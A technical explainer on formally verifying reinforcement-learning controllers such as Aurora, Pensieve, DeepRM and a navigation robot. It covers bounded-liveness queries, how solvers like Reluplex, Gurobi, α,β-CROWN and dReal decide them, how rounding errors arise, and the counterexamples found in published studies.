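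Overlapping histories make these loops very regular. If Aurora returns to its first state after two steps, the history has shifted by two places but is unchanged, so every entry must equal the entry two places later. The first history is therefore (e, f, e, f, …, e, f) and the next is (f, e, f, e, …, f, e), where e and f each stand for the three statistics of one interval. The solver has to find only six input numbers. In a one-step loop, all ten entries are equal, so it has to find only three. Kazak and colleagues used a constant history of this kind in their earlier test of Custard.

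The network's input repeats in such a loop. Aurora's sending rate is not part of that input, so the rate can fall a little on each pass while the history stays the same. A real connection could stay in this loop forever only if the environment kept producing the same statistics at ever lower rates.

Some infinite failures contain no loop. Suppose the vehicle must stop at some point, so the good states are those with v = 0. If it starts at distance 5 with speed 1.4, its speed in successive states is 1.4, 1.4, 1.4, 0.6, −1.6, −4.4 and −5.6, and then stays at −5.6 as the vehicle backs away. The speed is never 0, so the run breaks the requirement, but no state recurs because the distance keeps growing.

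The loop query is UNSAT at every depth for this vehicle. The brake can only lower the speed, so a run can return to an earlier state only if the speed has not changed. The distance must also be the same, which is possible only at speed 0, a good state. Eliyahu and colleagues leave such loop-free violations to future work.

Yang and colleagues encode liveness in almost the opposite way, as a search for a sequence of distinct states, none of which is good. This query would catch the vehicle as it backs away, although k such states in a row do not prove that a good one never follows. But because the formula as printed excludes every sequence with a repeated state, a controller stuck for ever in a single bad state would pass from depth 2 on. To cover both kinds of failure, an engineer also needs the loop query.

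### When a counter makes loops impossible

Pensieve's count of remaining video chunks falls by one at each transition, so no two states in a run can satisfy the condition xₖ = xᵢ. The loop query would therefore return UNSAT even for a network that always chose the worst resolution.

Eliyahu and colleagues replace it with a query that they call bounded liveness:

∃ x₁, …, xₖ : I(x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ ¬G(xₘ) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(xₖ).

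The user chooses m. The states before xₘ can be good or not, but no state from xₘ to the end can be good. No state has to repeat.

One requirement for Pensieve is that a video should not play entirely at the lowest resolution over a fast connection. A state is not good if the buffer holds at least 4 seconds of video, each earlier chunk took less than 4 seconds to download, and the network selects the lowest resolution. The first chunk has already arrived when the run begins, so k states describe a video of k + 1 chunks. At depth 8, the video has 9 chunks and lasts 36 seconds.

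In a safety query, k only limits the length of the trajectories the solver searches, and raising it usually gives the solver more failures to find. In a bounded-liveness query, k and m are also part of the requirement, because they determine how many poor decisions in a row are too many. Raising k makes this query harder to satisfy. For example, if a controller needs five steps to react to better conditions, a query with m = 1 is SAT at depth 3 and UNSAT at depth 8.

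Eliyahu and colleagues note that bounded liveness fits neither of the usual classes, safety and liveness, because it concerns finite sequences but a violation requires more than one bad state. Amir and colleagues later classify the same Pensieve requirements as safety properties, reasoning that every download ends.

### Which controllers fit into the query

Copying a network k times works only if the network gives one action for each state. Eliyahu and colleagues defend their restriction to deterministic policies by pointing out that this kind of decision problem always has an optimal deterministic policy. But many training methods produce randomized policies, because randomness makes the controller explore. Randomness can also keep an imperfect controller from getting stuck.

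The existence of a failing trajectory may mean little for a random policy, because almost any sequence of actions can have some small probability. For this case, *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) combines the policy and the environment into one probabilistic model and uses a different kind of tool, Storm, to measure how safe the policy is. One alternative in its experiments follows only the most probable actions, much as the whiRL variants of Pensieve and DeepRM do. According to the paper, earlier methods for random policies scale poorly to networks with many layers and neurons.

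whiRL also requires feedforward networks, which keep no memory between evaluations. A recurrent network passes a hidden state from each evaluation to the next. An engineer could add the hidden state to x and link the copies through it, and if the run began with the network's true initial memory, the result would be exact for k steps. The difficulty comes with a search that starts in the middle of operation, as Aurora's does. Marzari and colleagues explain that the solver then needs to know which hidden states a real history could have produced, and that the usual over-approximations admit some that none could. Most existing methods unroll a recurrent network over a fixed number of steps and allow small disturbances of its inputs, which leaves this question aside.

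The last restriction is that nearly all the verifiers whiRL could use accept only linear and piecewise-linear constraints. This applies to I, T, B and G as well as to the network. OVERT's straight-line enclosures relax the restriction for the environment but introduce some slack. Verifiers still largely cannot handle transformers, the networks behind today's language models, because their attention and softmax operations are not piecewise linear and their inputs are histories of varying length. Marzari and colleagues list one tool, α,β-CROWN, that can check a single evaluation of a transformer. They rate it as ready for use on feedforward and recurrent policies, but not on transformer policies.

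Some researchers verify decision-tree policies instead of neural networks, since trees are easier to analyze. This removes the restrictions on the network but not those on the rest of the query. *VESPA* (2026), a method for verifying and adapting tree policies, still needs a known model of the environment, and its proofs cover only a limited number of steps.

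## How the solvers find a trajectory or rule one out

In a depth-k query, the vehicle's equations, the box of starting values and the condition for a crash are all linear constraints, which the simplex method handles well. Only the ReLUs are nonlinear. Each ReLU is either inactive, when it outputs 0, or active, when it passes its input on unchanged. Once every ReLU is fixed in one of these two phases, the whole query is linear.

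A solver could try every combination of ReLU phases, solving one linear problem for each. A network with n ReLUs has 2ⁿ combinations, and Eliyahu and colleagues point out that k copies of the network have 2^(kn). At depth 10, Aurora's 480 ReLUs would give more than 10^144 linear problems. Katz and colleagues showed that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. In practice, solvers often finish much sooner because they can determine the phases of many ReLUs without trying both.

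### Simplex first, ReLUs later

Simplex keeps a current value for every variable and a table of equations. Each equation expresses one variable, called basic, in terms of others, called non-basic. The solver can move a non-basic variable anywhere within its bounds, and the basic variables change to keep the equations true. If a basic variable is outside its bounds, the solver looks for a non-basic variable that can move in a direction that brings the basic one back toward its bounds, then swaps the two in the table, a step called a pivot. If no non-basic variable can do this, the constraints contradict each other and the answer is UNSAT.

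Reluplex extends simplex to handle ReLUs but doesn't enforce them at first. It gives each ReLU an input variable and an output variable, and requires only that the output is not negative. Simplex then looks for values that satisfy the linear constraints. If an output variable doesn't equal the ReLU of its input variable, the solver changes one of the two so that it does, then runs simplex again in case the change has pushed another variable out of bounds.

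The braking vehicle at depth 4, with a starting speed of up to 2, needs very little of this. The solver first works out bounds. Since d₁ and d₂ are never below 3, the first two ReLUs output 0, which again gives

d₄ = d₁ − 3v₁.

The bounds leave the third ReLU undecided, because 3 − d₃ can be anything from −1 to 2. But its output b₃ affects only the speed v₄, which no other constraint in the query limits. The bounds also rule out a crash in the first three states, so the solver only has to decide whether d₁ − 3v₁ can be 0 or less.

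With these simplifications, a run of Reluplex could go as follows:

1. All values start at 0. The solver moves d₁ to 5 and v₁ to 1, the nearest values within their bounds. This makes d₄ equal to 2, which is too high for a crash.
2. A lower d₁ or a higher v₁ would reduce d₄. Since d₁ is already at its minimum, the solver pivots d₄ with v₁, which turns the equation into v₁ = (d₁ − d₄)/3. Setting d₄ to 0 gives v₁ = 5/3, which is within bounds.
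3. Now d₃ is 5/3, so b₃ should be 4/3, but its current value is 0. The solver changes it to 4/3, which lowers v₄ from 5/3 to 1/3. Everything now fits, and the answer is SAT.

The distances in this trajectory are 5, 3.33, 1.67 and 0. The crash is gentler than the one at speed 2 in the earlier table, because the solver stops at the first solution it finds and does not search for the worst one.

### A ReLU that has to be split

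Now limit the starting speed to 1.4 and search to depth 5. Passing the bounds forward one step at a time gives the following ranges:

| Quantity | Range | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 − d₁ | −3 to −2 | b₁ = 0 |
| 3 − d₂ | −2 to −0.6 | b₂ = 0 |
| 3 − d₃ | −1 to 0.8 | b₃ undecided |
| 3 − d₄ | 0 to 2.2 | b₄ = 3 − d₄, which affects only v₅ |
| d₅ | −0.6 to 2.8 | crash not ruled out |

This time the undecided ReLU matters. Braking at x₃ changes the speed with which the vehicle leaves x₄, so that

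d₅ = d₁ − 4v₁ + b₃.

Simplex starts with b₃ = 0 and reaches d₅ = 0 by raising v₁ to 1.25. At that speed d₃ is 2.5, so b₃ should be 0.5. The solver makes that change, but harder braking keeps the vehicle farther from the obstacle, so a crash now requires a speed of 1.375. At 1.375 the network would brake by 0.75, and a crash would then require a speed of about 1.44, which is over the limit. The solver lowers b₃ to 0.6 to bring the speed back to 1.4, but at 1.4 the network brakes by 0.8, and setting b₃ to 0.8 pushes the speed over the limit again.

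Repairs alone would never end this. Katz and colleagues therefore had their program count the repairs to each ReLU, and once the count reached five, it split the problem in two. They chose the number by experiment. For the vehicle, the two cases are:

- If the third ReLU is inactive, then d₃ ≥ 3 and b₃ = 0. The last distance is d₅ = d₃ − 2v₁, which is at least 3 − 2.8 = 0.2.
- If it is active, then b₃ = 3 − d₃. The last distance is d₅ = 3 − 2v₁, which is again at least 0.2.

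Neither case allows a crash, so the solver returns UNSAT. It has ruled out a crash within five states for all of the infinitely many starting states in the box by checking two linear problems.

### Keeping the number of splits down

A split in a large network often fixes other ReLUs too. If an equation gives x as a weighted sum of other variables, the solver computes a lower bound for x from the lower bounds of the variables with positive weights and the upper bounds of those with negative weights. When a split narrows one variable's range, equations like this can tighten the bounds in later layers and, in a depth-k query, in later states. On the aircraft networks with 300 ReLUs, Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to fix all the others.

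The solver can also use contradictions to skip work. Suppose it has made eight nested splits and finds that some variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound. If the contradiction follows from the fifth split, the solver can undo the eighth, seventh and sixth at once, without trying the other phase of each.

Even so, large queries can take a long time. Proving that one requirement held for 41 of the aircraft networks took 394,517 seconds in total, or about 2.7 hours per network. Each proof needed about 37,000 splits on average, a negligible fraction of 2³⁰⁰. The solver ran out of time on four more networks for the same requirement.

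Marabou is the successor to Reluplex. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026) used version 2, which includes the Deep Sum-of-Infeasibilities procedure. This procedure adds up the ReLU mismatches and tries to reduce the total to 0, rather than repairing them one by one. Marabou can also split a query into independent parts and solve them in parallel.

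Eliyahu and colleagues ran whiRL on a single thread, and queries took much longer as the number of network copies grew. For the slowest of their Aurora requirements, queries took seconds up to depth 3, minutes at depths 4 to 6, and hours at depths 7 and 8. From depth 9 on, queries did not finish within 24 hours.

### General-purpose solvers and smooth curves

Z3, a widely used SMT solver, was not designed for neural networks. It accepts many kinds of constraints, which an engineer can combine freely with "and", "or" and "not". A ReLU with input z and output b becomes

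(z ≥ 0 and b = z) or (z < 0 and b = 0).

Z3 has no built-in way to use the fact that hundreds of these choices belong to one network, or to repair a ReLU when that might take less computation than splitting it. Like most SMT solvers, it also calculates with exact fractions. This avoids rounding errors, but Katz and colleagues write that it is usually at least ten times slower than the floating-point arithmetic of ordinary programs. A large network can require millions of pivots, and the numerators and denominators may grow very long.

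One test compared Reluplex with four general solvers on eight queries about two of the aircraft networks. Each query was about whether some output could reach a given value, and each solver had four hours per query. Every query had a solution. Reluplex found all eight, taking between 2 and 93 seconds for each, while Yices and MathSAT found two each and Z3 and CVC4 found none. Reluplex's inventors ran the test with the solvers of 2017, so the exact times mean little today. The test also didn't measure how well the solvers prove that no solution exists, because no query was UNSAT. The result still explains why researchers built special solvers for networks.

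dReal accepts something that neither Z3's usual fragment of linear arithmetic nor Reluplex can express: sines, exponentials and other smooth curves. An engineer could give it the pendulum's equations directly, without the straight-line enclosures of OVERT. The price is a tolerance δ. No algorithm can decide all constraints of this kind exactly, so dReal may return SAT for values that satisfy them only to within δ. An UNSAT answer still holds for the exact constraints.

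For example, if the vehicle's speed limit is 1.49, the smallest possible distance at depth 5 is 3 − 2.98 = 0.02. With a tolerance of 0.05, dReal could report a crash at that distance, as a transition relation with too much slack would also allow. A tolerance of 0.001 would be small enough to rule out the crash.

Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, used dReal to check a network that predicts which states a moving object can reach. The network is not a controller, and it has one hidden layer of 16 neurons with sine activations. dReal searched for a point where the network's error exceeded a set limit. With a limit of 0.30, it took 1,367 seconds to prove that no such point existed. With a limit of 0.27, it found a counterexample in 22 seconds. After the researchers retrained the network near that point, dReal proved the 0.27 limit in 2,735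 seconds.

The difference in time makes sense because a search can stop at the first counterexample, while a proof has to cover the whole region. The formulas in this test also contain derivatives of the network, so the times don't apply directly to a controller. But Solanki and colleagues say that dReal limits the size of the networks they can use, and a trajectory query would multiply that size by k.

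### Phases as whole numbers

Mixed-integer programming, long used in industrial planning, handles problems in which some variables can take any value and others must be whole numbers. Solvers such as CPLEX and Gurobi build on decades of work on these problems. To use them on a network, an engineer represents the phase of each ReLU with a variable p that is either 0 or 1.

Dethise, Canini and Narodytska, in *Analyzing Learning-Based Networked Systems with Formal Verification*, did this for Pensieve. Applied to the vehicle's third ReLU, the method uses a second non-negative variable s₃ for the part that the ReLU cuts off:

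3 − d₃ = b₃ − s₃, with s₃ = 0 if p = 1, and b₃ = 0 if p = 0.

The solver first allows p to be a fraction, which makes the problem linear, and branches on p only if the linear problem doesn't decide the query. It doesn't need to branch in the depth-5 query. Since s₃ can't be negative, b₃ is at least 3 − d₃ whatever p is. Substituting this into d₅ = d₃ − 2v₁ + b₃ gives d₅ ≥ 3 − 2v₁ ≥ 0.2, which rules out a crash. The basic Reluplex procedure has to split because it starts with only b₃ ≥ 0.

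Larger networks show the same pattern. In the eight-query test, Gurobi solved three queries in about a second each and timed out on the other five. According to its logs, those five were the only queries on which it had to split cases.

Dethise and colleagues' queries each concern a single decision by Pensieve, whose network has about 110,000 trainable parameters. Most queries took less than 20 seconds. In one query, they fixed an ordinary situation and asked whether arbitrary download times could change the chosen bitrate. CPLEX did not finish in an hour. When only the four most recent download times could vary, it proved in about 7 seconds that the chosen bitrate could not change.

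They also examined earlier researchers' observation that Pensieve almost never picks 1,200 kilobits per second. They proved that if the last four throughput measurements are all 1,200, this bitrate never gets the highest score, whatever the other inputs are. The original version of Pensieve does choose it occasionally, but only because it picks bitrates at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores.

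Like Marabou, mixed-integer solvers need functions made of straight pieces. The network in RL-Cache, a controller that decides which files a server should keep, used a smooth function called ELU, so Dethise and colleagues replaced it with a shifted ReLU, max(−1, x). They found that this rarely mattered in practice. However, the two functions differ by as much as 0.37 (at x = −1), so a proof or counterexample for the modified network may not hold for the original.

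### Branch and bound

α,β-CROWN avoids solving a linear program for most of its work. It encloses each undecided ReLU between straight lines and passes the resulting bounds through the network, which takes little more than a series of matrix multiplications. If the bounds rule out a violation, the proof is complete. Otherwise the solver divides the problem into smaller parts and computes tighter bounds for each. This is called branch and bound.

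The α in the name refers to the slope of the lower line. For any α between 0 and 1, the line αz never rises above ReLU(z), so the vehicle's last distance satisfies

d₅ ≥ d₃ − 2v₁ + α(3 − d₃).

The smallest value of the right-hand side over all starts with d₁ between 5 and 6 and v₁ between 1 and 1.4 is 0.8α − 0.6. With α = 0 the bound is −0.6, no better than in the table of ranges above. With α = 1 it is 0.2, which proves the vehicle safe without any branching. A large network has thousands of slopes like α, and α,β-CROWN adjusts them step by step to improve the bound, much as training adjusts weights. The β stands for further adjustable numbers that account for the phases chosen in earlier splits.

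The solver can branch on the phase of a ReLU or halve the range of an input. Halving ranges suits queries with few inputs. The vehicle's query has only two free starting values, but Aurora's has 57 input values at depth 10, so halving every range once would produce 2⁵⁷ boxes.

α,β-CROWN won the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) each year from 2021 to 2023. This does not make it the best choice for every controller, as the comparison by Zangooei and colleagues shows.

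### Three solvers on three controllers

The tool diffRL checks whether a small change in a controller's input can cause a large or senseless change in its action. For instance, Pensieve shouldn't choose a much lower bitrate because the measured throughput has gone up slightly. Each query contains two copies of the network, one with input x and the other with x + s, where s is a small change. The query is about as large as one for a search to depth 2, but a constraint on s connects the copies instead of a transition relation.

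A controller such as Pensieve takes the action with the highest score, which solvers can't easily express when the action isn't known in advance. diffRL therefore makes a separate query for every forbidden pair of actions. Pensieve has six bitrates, and six pairs amount to a drop of three levels or more. A CMARS controller with 30 possible actions needs 105 queries for the same kind of requirement. (CMARS assigns radio capacity to groups of mobile users.)

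Zangooei and colleagues gave Marabou, Gurobi and α,β-CROWN 600 seconds per query on a machine with an Intel Xeon processor. The results varied widely:

- **Pensieve.** They trained one version with 27,142 parameters and one with 103,174. Marabou could not run either because it doesn't support the way the network divides up its inputs. For the larger version, only one of the two other solvers managed to settle about 60% of the queries that had an answer at all. The smaller version earned nearly the same reward and left about 45% fewer queries unsolved.
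- **CMARS.** For controllers with two layers of 32 nodes, Gurobi was the only solver to finish every query. With three layers, it began to time out. Marabou then found up to 30% more violations than Gurobi on the version with 15 actions, while α,β-CROWN finished every query on the version with 30.
- **Aurora.** This version has 9 inputs instead of whiRL's 30, but much larger layers, with 128 nodes each. When the queries covered the middle 70% of each input's range, all three solvers proved all three requirements. Over the full ranges, Gurobi found a violation of each, and the other two timed out.

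The proofs for Aurora cover only about 4% of the input space, because they include 70% of each of nine input ranges (0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04). The excluded part contains extremes such as a latency ratio close to its minimum of 1, which a sender measures on an uncongested link.

Some violations are large. In one state of a lightly loaded network, CMARS assigns 3 units of capacity, but changing the inputs by no more than 0.001 makes it assign 29. Like any single-step counterexample, this one may involve a state that the closed loop cannot reach. If a counterexample is unrealistic, Zangooei and colleagues recommend narrowing the ranges and trying again.

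diffRL's developers present it as an advance over earlier tools, including whiRL, which they say can check only "point properties", where the state and action are fixed to particular values. For Aurora, whiRL's requirement for links with shallow buffers contradicts this, because it covers a region in 30 dimensions with no upper limit on the ten sending ratios. The description fits Pensieve better, because Eliyahu and colleagues had to fix one of two related inputs. But the description doesn't fit Dethise and colleagues' proof about 1,200 kilobits per second, which fixes only 4 of 25 inputs and lets the rest vary.

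diffRL adds a comparison between two inputs, so a user can require that similar situations lead to similar actions without knowing which action is right. In whiRL, the user has to specify which action is wrong in a given region.

### When rounding changes the answer

The crash that simplex found at depth 4 ends at a distance of exactly 0. This is typical, because simplex moves variables only as far as their bounds. Rounding can therefore remove the crash when the trajectory is replayed. Neural networks commonly run in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits, so 5/3 becomes roughly 1.6666666. If a simulator also rounds every subtraction to single precision, the vehicle's distance at x₄ comes out as 0.00000024 instead of 0, and the replay shows no crash.

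An exact solver such as Z3 would not have prevented this. The starting speed of 5/3 does lead to a distance of 0 according to the equations, but the simulator solves slightly different ones. In this case the mistake would show up one step later, when the vehicle is 0.33 past the edge of the obstacle. A violation that depends on two actions having nearly equal scores could disappear altogether, since a tiny difference might make the network select the other action.

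Running the network on the returned values exposes errors of this kind and takes almost no compute. An engineer can also avoid most of them by requiring a clearer violation. If a crash has to satisfy d ≤ −0.001, rounding errors of less than a millionth can't bring d back above 0. For a proof, the margin should go the other way. If the solver finds no state with d ≤ 0.001, small errors can't have made it miss a real crash at d ≤ 0.

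Wrong UNSAT answers are more dangerous because they come with no trajectory to replay. Suppose the speed limit is exactly 5/3. The vehicle can then just touch the obstacle at x₄, but a solver that stores the limit as 1.6666666 calculates a smallest distance of 0.0000002 and returns UNSAT. Errors can grow much larger over millions of pivots because each table is computed from the previous one.

Katz and colleagues took precautions against such growth. Their program avoided dividing by very small numbers. After every 5,000 pivots, it put the current values into the original equations and added up the discrepancies. If the total exceeded 10⁻⁶, the program rebuilt the table from the original in a short series of pivots. Most experiments needed no more than two repairs. Katz and colleagues say these precautions increase confidence in the results but don't guarantee that the results are correct.

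In mixed-integer programming, the phases can introduce another error, because a solver accepts a value of p that is only close to a whole number. The constraint b₃ ≤ 0.8p is a common way to switch off the vehicle's third ReLU when p = 0, where 0.8 is the largest output that the bounds allow. If the solver accepts p = 0.00001 as 0, b₃ can still be 0.000008, which is harmless. But if an engineer has no good bound and writes 1,000,000p to be safe, b₃ can be 10, which is enough braking to prevent any crash even though the ReLU should be off. Dethise and colleagues ran CPLEX with a precision of 10⁻⁸ and regard the remaining error as negligible.

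Comparing solvers catches some of these mistakes. If Marabou returns SAT and Gurobi returns UNSAT for the same query, at least one of them is wrong, or someone has translated the query incorrectly. This check works only when both solvers finish, and only Gurobi finished on the full-range Aurora queries.

### Proofs that a small program can check

A solver can also support an UNSAT answer with a proof. For linear constraints, a proof is just a list of multipliers. In the vehicle's depth-5 query, if the third ReLU is inactive, the relevant constraints are

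d₅ = d₃ − 2v₁, d₃ ≥ 3, v₁ ≤ 1.4, d₅ ≤ 0.

Multiplying the speed limit by 2 and subtracting it from d₃ ≥ 3 gives d₅ ≥ 0.2, which contradicts d₅ ≤ 0. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist for every set of linear constraints that has no solution. The active case needs only the multiplier 2 for the speed limit. The complete proof is the split and one list of multipliers for each side.

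A separate program can check this proof with exact fractions. It has to confirm that the two cases cover every possible input to the ReLU and that each list of multipliers leads to a contradiction. It doesn't need to repeat the search or rely on the solver's pivots, so the solver can use fast floating-point arithmetic to find the multipliers. If rounding has made them slightly wrong, the checker will either still reach a contradiction or reject the proof.

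The drawback is that these proofs can be large. A proof with 37,000 splits, the average for the aircraft requirement above, ends in about as many cases, and each case needs its own multipliers. Checking the proof confirms only that the constraints in the query have no solution. It can't detect whether the engineer left wet roads out of T, or whether the network in the vehicle rounds numbers differently from the network in the query.

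## Trajectories found in network controllers and robots

In 2021, Eliyahu and colleagues used whiRL to check ten requirements on Aurora, Pensieve and DeepRM. All three networks are small: Aurora's has 48 neurons in a single hidden layer, Pensieve's has 384 neurons and DeepRM's has 20. The solver found violations of six requirements:

| Controller | Requirement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | On an excellent link, the rate does not stay the same for ever | No counterexample up to k = 10 |
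| Aurora | On an excellent link, the rate eventually rises | Counterexample at k = 2 |
| Aurora | Under heavy packet loss, the rate falls at once | Counterexample at k = 1 |
| Aurora | Under lasting heavy packet loss, the rate eventually falls | No counterexample up to k = 8 |
| Pensieve | Over a fast connection, a video does not play entirely at the lowest quality | Counterexamples at every k from 2 to 8 |
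| Pensieve | Over a slow connection, the quality does not stay above the lowest | No counterexample for k from 2 to 8 |
| DeepRM | With half the cluster free and five small jobs queued, the network does not wait | Holds |
| DeepRM | With the whole cluster free and one large job queued, the network does not wait | Counterexample at k = 1 |
| DeepRM | With the cluster full and five small jobs queued, the network waits | Counterexample at k = 1 |
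| DeepRM | With the cluster full and five large jobs queued, the network waits | Counterexample at k = 1 |

(The DeepRM rows follow the numbering in the paper's results, which clashes with the description next to it.)

Most of these counterexamples are barely trajectories, since only Pensieve's run through several different states. Of the other five, four have depth 1, and Aurora's failure on an excellent link is a loop from a single state back to itself. A solver could have found all five by checking a single evaluation of the network. They show how the network responds to a situation, but not how the closed loop would reach that situation.

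### Aurora slows down on an empty link

On a link with no packet loss and almost no delay beyond the minimum, Aurora can keep lowering its sending rate to the lowest possible rate and stay there. In the loop the solver found, the three statistics have the same values in every interval of the history, and the neural network outputs a negative value in response.

This loop is fairly believable, because the conditions that make the controller slow down persist after it does. A link that loses no packets at 40 megabits per second will normally lose none at 39. With an output of −1 at each step, the rate would halve in about 28 steps. Only the latency gradient needs checking, because a constant nonzero gradient is inconsistent with a constant latency ratio. A tester can set the gradient to 0 and run the network once to see whether the output is still negative.

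In their paper on whiRL 2.0, however, Amir and colleagues report a proof of the same requirement for runs of any length. The two results cannot both be true of the same network, because repeating the loop gives a run of any length in which the rate never rises. Amir and colleagues trained several versions of Aurora for another experiment, so the proof may concern a different network from the one with the counterexample, but they do not say so. They describe the requirement as one that the first whiRL could not verify, although Eliyahu and colleagues had reported that it was false.

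Aurora's other failure occurs on links with shallow buffers. The solver found a history with high and strongly fluctuating losses for which the network outputs 0, so the sending rate stays the same. The query allowed any output of 0 or more, and simplex tends to stop at a bound, so Aurora may still speed up under other such histories.

Fluctuation in the sending ratio mattered for some networks. Amir and colleagues trained their versions of Aurora on the same data until each had about the same average reward as the original, then examined the cases in which those versions failed to slow down. In some versions, every counterexample had a highest sending ratio at least twice the lowest, while in others only the absolute level of the losses mattered. This difference did not show in the rewards.

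One such bad decision may do little damage if the next one is right, so Eliyahu and colleagues also searched for a loop in which Aurora never slows down under heavy loss. They found none up to depth 8, which covers repeating patterns of up to seven steps.

### Pensieve stays at the lowest quality

The Pensieve counterexamples are seven videos lasting 12 to 36 seconds. In each, the first chunk has already arrived at the default quality, which is the second lowest. Pensieve then downloads every remaining chunk at the lowest quality, despite the fast connection. In the longest video, it makes this choice eight times.

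Whether all of these choices are mistakes depends on the download times. Suppose a chunk at the lowest quality takes 3.9 seconds to arrive, which is within the 4-second limit for a fast connection. A chunk with twice as much data would take 7.8 seconds and play for only 4, so staying at the lowest quality would be sensible. Eliyahu and colleagues write that the inputs in their counterexamples indicated that Pensieve could and should have chosen a higher quality. The first decision supports this, since a chunk of the second-lowest quality had just arrived in time. For the later decisions, whether they are right depends on the download times the solver chose.

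Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that the reward caused the problem. Pensieve's training heavily penalizes pauses in playback, and a controller that stays at the lowest quality runs little risk of a pause. This would also explain why the solver found no violation of the opposite requirement, that Pensieve should not keep choosing higher qualities when the connection is slow. They suggest that a stronger reward for using the available bandwidth might help.

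### DeepRM prefers the second job in the queue

The cluster in the DeepRM study has 10 units of processor capacity and 10 of memory. A small job needs one unit of each for one time step, while a large job needs the whole cluster for 20 steps. When the cluster is full, no job in the queue can start, so the network should wait. The solver found states in which the network tries to start a job anyway.

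Amir and colleagues later showed that these states are typical. They let the cluster's usage take any value and proved that, whenever the queue contains five identical jobs, the network scores starting the second job higher than waiting. DeepRM therefore never waits with such a queue, whether the cluster is empty or full. One test run with a full cluster would have exposed the failure without a solver, but it would not have proved that the failure happens every time.

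The harm this does depends on the software around the network. If that software ignores jobs that don't fit, trying to start one has the same effect as waiting. Otherwise, the cluster may become overloaded.

The same proof helps resolve the contradiction in the original paper. Eliyahu and colleagues write that the first DeepRM requirement held, but their explanation, that the network will schedule a single large job when all resources are free, matches the second requirement in their list. The first concerns a half-full cluster with five small jobs. If both papers used the same network, the first requirement must hold, because the network never waits when five identical jobs are in the queue. The proof does not cover a queue with one job, so it remains unclear whether DeepRM leaves a single large job waiting on an empty cluster. When Amir and colleagues summarize the earlier results, they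 omit this requirement and list only three for DeepRM.

### Retrained networks and chosen thresholds

Eliyahu and colleagues advise readers to take their negative results "with a grain of salt", partly because they ran the solver only on the retrained Aurora and the deterministic variants of Pensieve and DeepRM, not on the original controllers.

For Pensieve, removing the randomness could make a large difference. If the original version chose the lowest quality with 60% probability at every step, it would do so eight times in a row in fewer than 2% of cases, while the variant would do so every time. Conversely, a random controller may sometimes make a bad choice that the variant always avoids.

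Their second reason is that some of the systems have hand-written rules that override the network when its choice looks unreasonable. The 2021 study covered only the networks, so a requirement that a network violates may still hold for the complete system. A user can add such rules to T and check the combination.

They also note that the results depend on the training data and the length of training. To see whether more training would have removed the failures, they ran the same checks on Aurora during a training run of seven episodes. The two requirements that passed at the end already passed after the first episode, and the other two failed throughout, though seven episodes is a short run. In a ten-episode training run, Pensieve also learned early on to meet the requirement that it passed. Their explanation is that a network quickly learns to avoid whatever the reward punishes severely,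 and may never learn to avoid the rest.

The researchers chose the thresholds in the requirements themselves and call them fairly ad hoc. For example, a latency ratio of 1.01 counts as excellent, but 1.02 does not. This matters more for the requirements that passed than for those that failed. A violation in a narrow range also exists in any wider range that contains it, but a search that finds nothing up to 1.01 might well find a violation up to 1.02.

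### 780 policies for a small robot

Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) applied the same approach to a physical robot in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*. The robot, a Turtlebot 3, is a research robot less than 20 centimeters high. It had to drive to a target without a map, using seven laser sensors, pointed 30 degrees apart, that each measured the distance to the nearest object in its direction. The policy network also received the angle and distance to the target. It had two hidden layers of 16 ReLUs each and chose among three actions: moving forward 5 centimeters, turning left 30 degrees, or turning right 30 degrees.

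The researchers trained the policies in a simulator, with a reward for getting closer to the target, a small penalty for every step, a bonus of 1 for arriving and a penalty of 1 for a collision. They used three training algorithms. DDQN learns to estimate the value of each action. Reinforce adjusts the probabilities of the actions directly. PPO also does this, but it uses a second network to estimate future rewards and limits how much the policy can change in one update. For each algorithm, they used 52 random seeds and kept five policies per seed from different stages of training, which gave 260 policies per algorithm and 780 in total.

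Every policy had a success rate of at least 96% in training, so the average results gave no reason to prefer one over another. Since a policy with that rate could still fail in up to one run in 25, the failures were less surprising than those of the simulated humanoid, which almost never fell. The aim was to find out which failures each policy was prone to.

Three of the six queries looked for collisions. In each, an obstacle is at most 18.5 centimeters from the sensor, either straight ahead or 30 degrees to one side, and every other direction is free for at least 20 centimeters. Moving forward counts as a violation because the sensor sits in the middle of the robot and the researchers allow 13.5 centimeters for the robot's body, so a single 5-centimeter step uses up the remaining gap. Each of these queries covers one evaluation of the network.

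The other three queries looked for loops in which the robot turns on the spot for ever. In the alternating loop it turns right, then left, and is back where it started. In the two full circles it makes twelve turns in the same direction. (Amir and colleagues give these queries depths of 2 and 12, because they do not count the return to the first state as another state.)

The loops are convincing because turning on the spot is easy to describe exactly. The sensors are 30 degrees apart, and each turn is 30 degrees. After a right turn, the readings (l₁, …, l₇) therefore become

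(l₂, …, l₇, l₈),

where only l₈ is new. The distance to the target stays the same, and the angle changes by a known amount. After twelve turns the robot has seen just twelve different distances, so the 108 inputs of twelve network copies come down to 14 numbers. As long as nothing in the arena moves, T permits no impossible steps. Moving forward would be much harder to describe, since the new readings would depend on the shapes of the obstacles.

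The robot's starting states are also easier to justify than Aurora's. Its inputs contain no record of its earlier actions, so no one has to explain how the network could have produced them. A tester can place obstacles at the distances the solver returned, put the robot in the middle and switch it on. The collision queries, however, begin with the obstacle already within 18.5 centimeters. A robot that always turns away at half a meter would never drive that close by itself, though someone might start it there or put a box in front of it.

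### Almost every policy failed

The solver returned SAT for the following numbers of policies, out of 260 for each algorithm. For the full circles, the numbers in brackets show how many queries had an answer at all:

| Violation | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision straight ahead | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| Collision on the left | 259 | 255 | 196 |
| Collision on the right | 258 | 252 | 207 |
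| Alternating loop | 260 | 145 | 214 |
| Full circles to the left | 56 (133) | 5 (190) | 26 (224) |
| Full circles to the right | 56 (117) | 120 (217) | 30 (228) |

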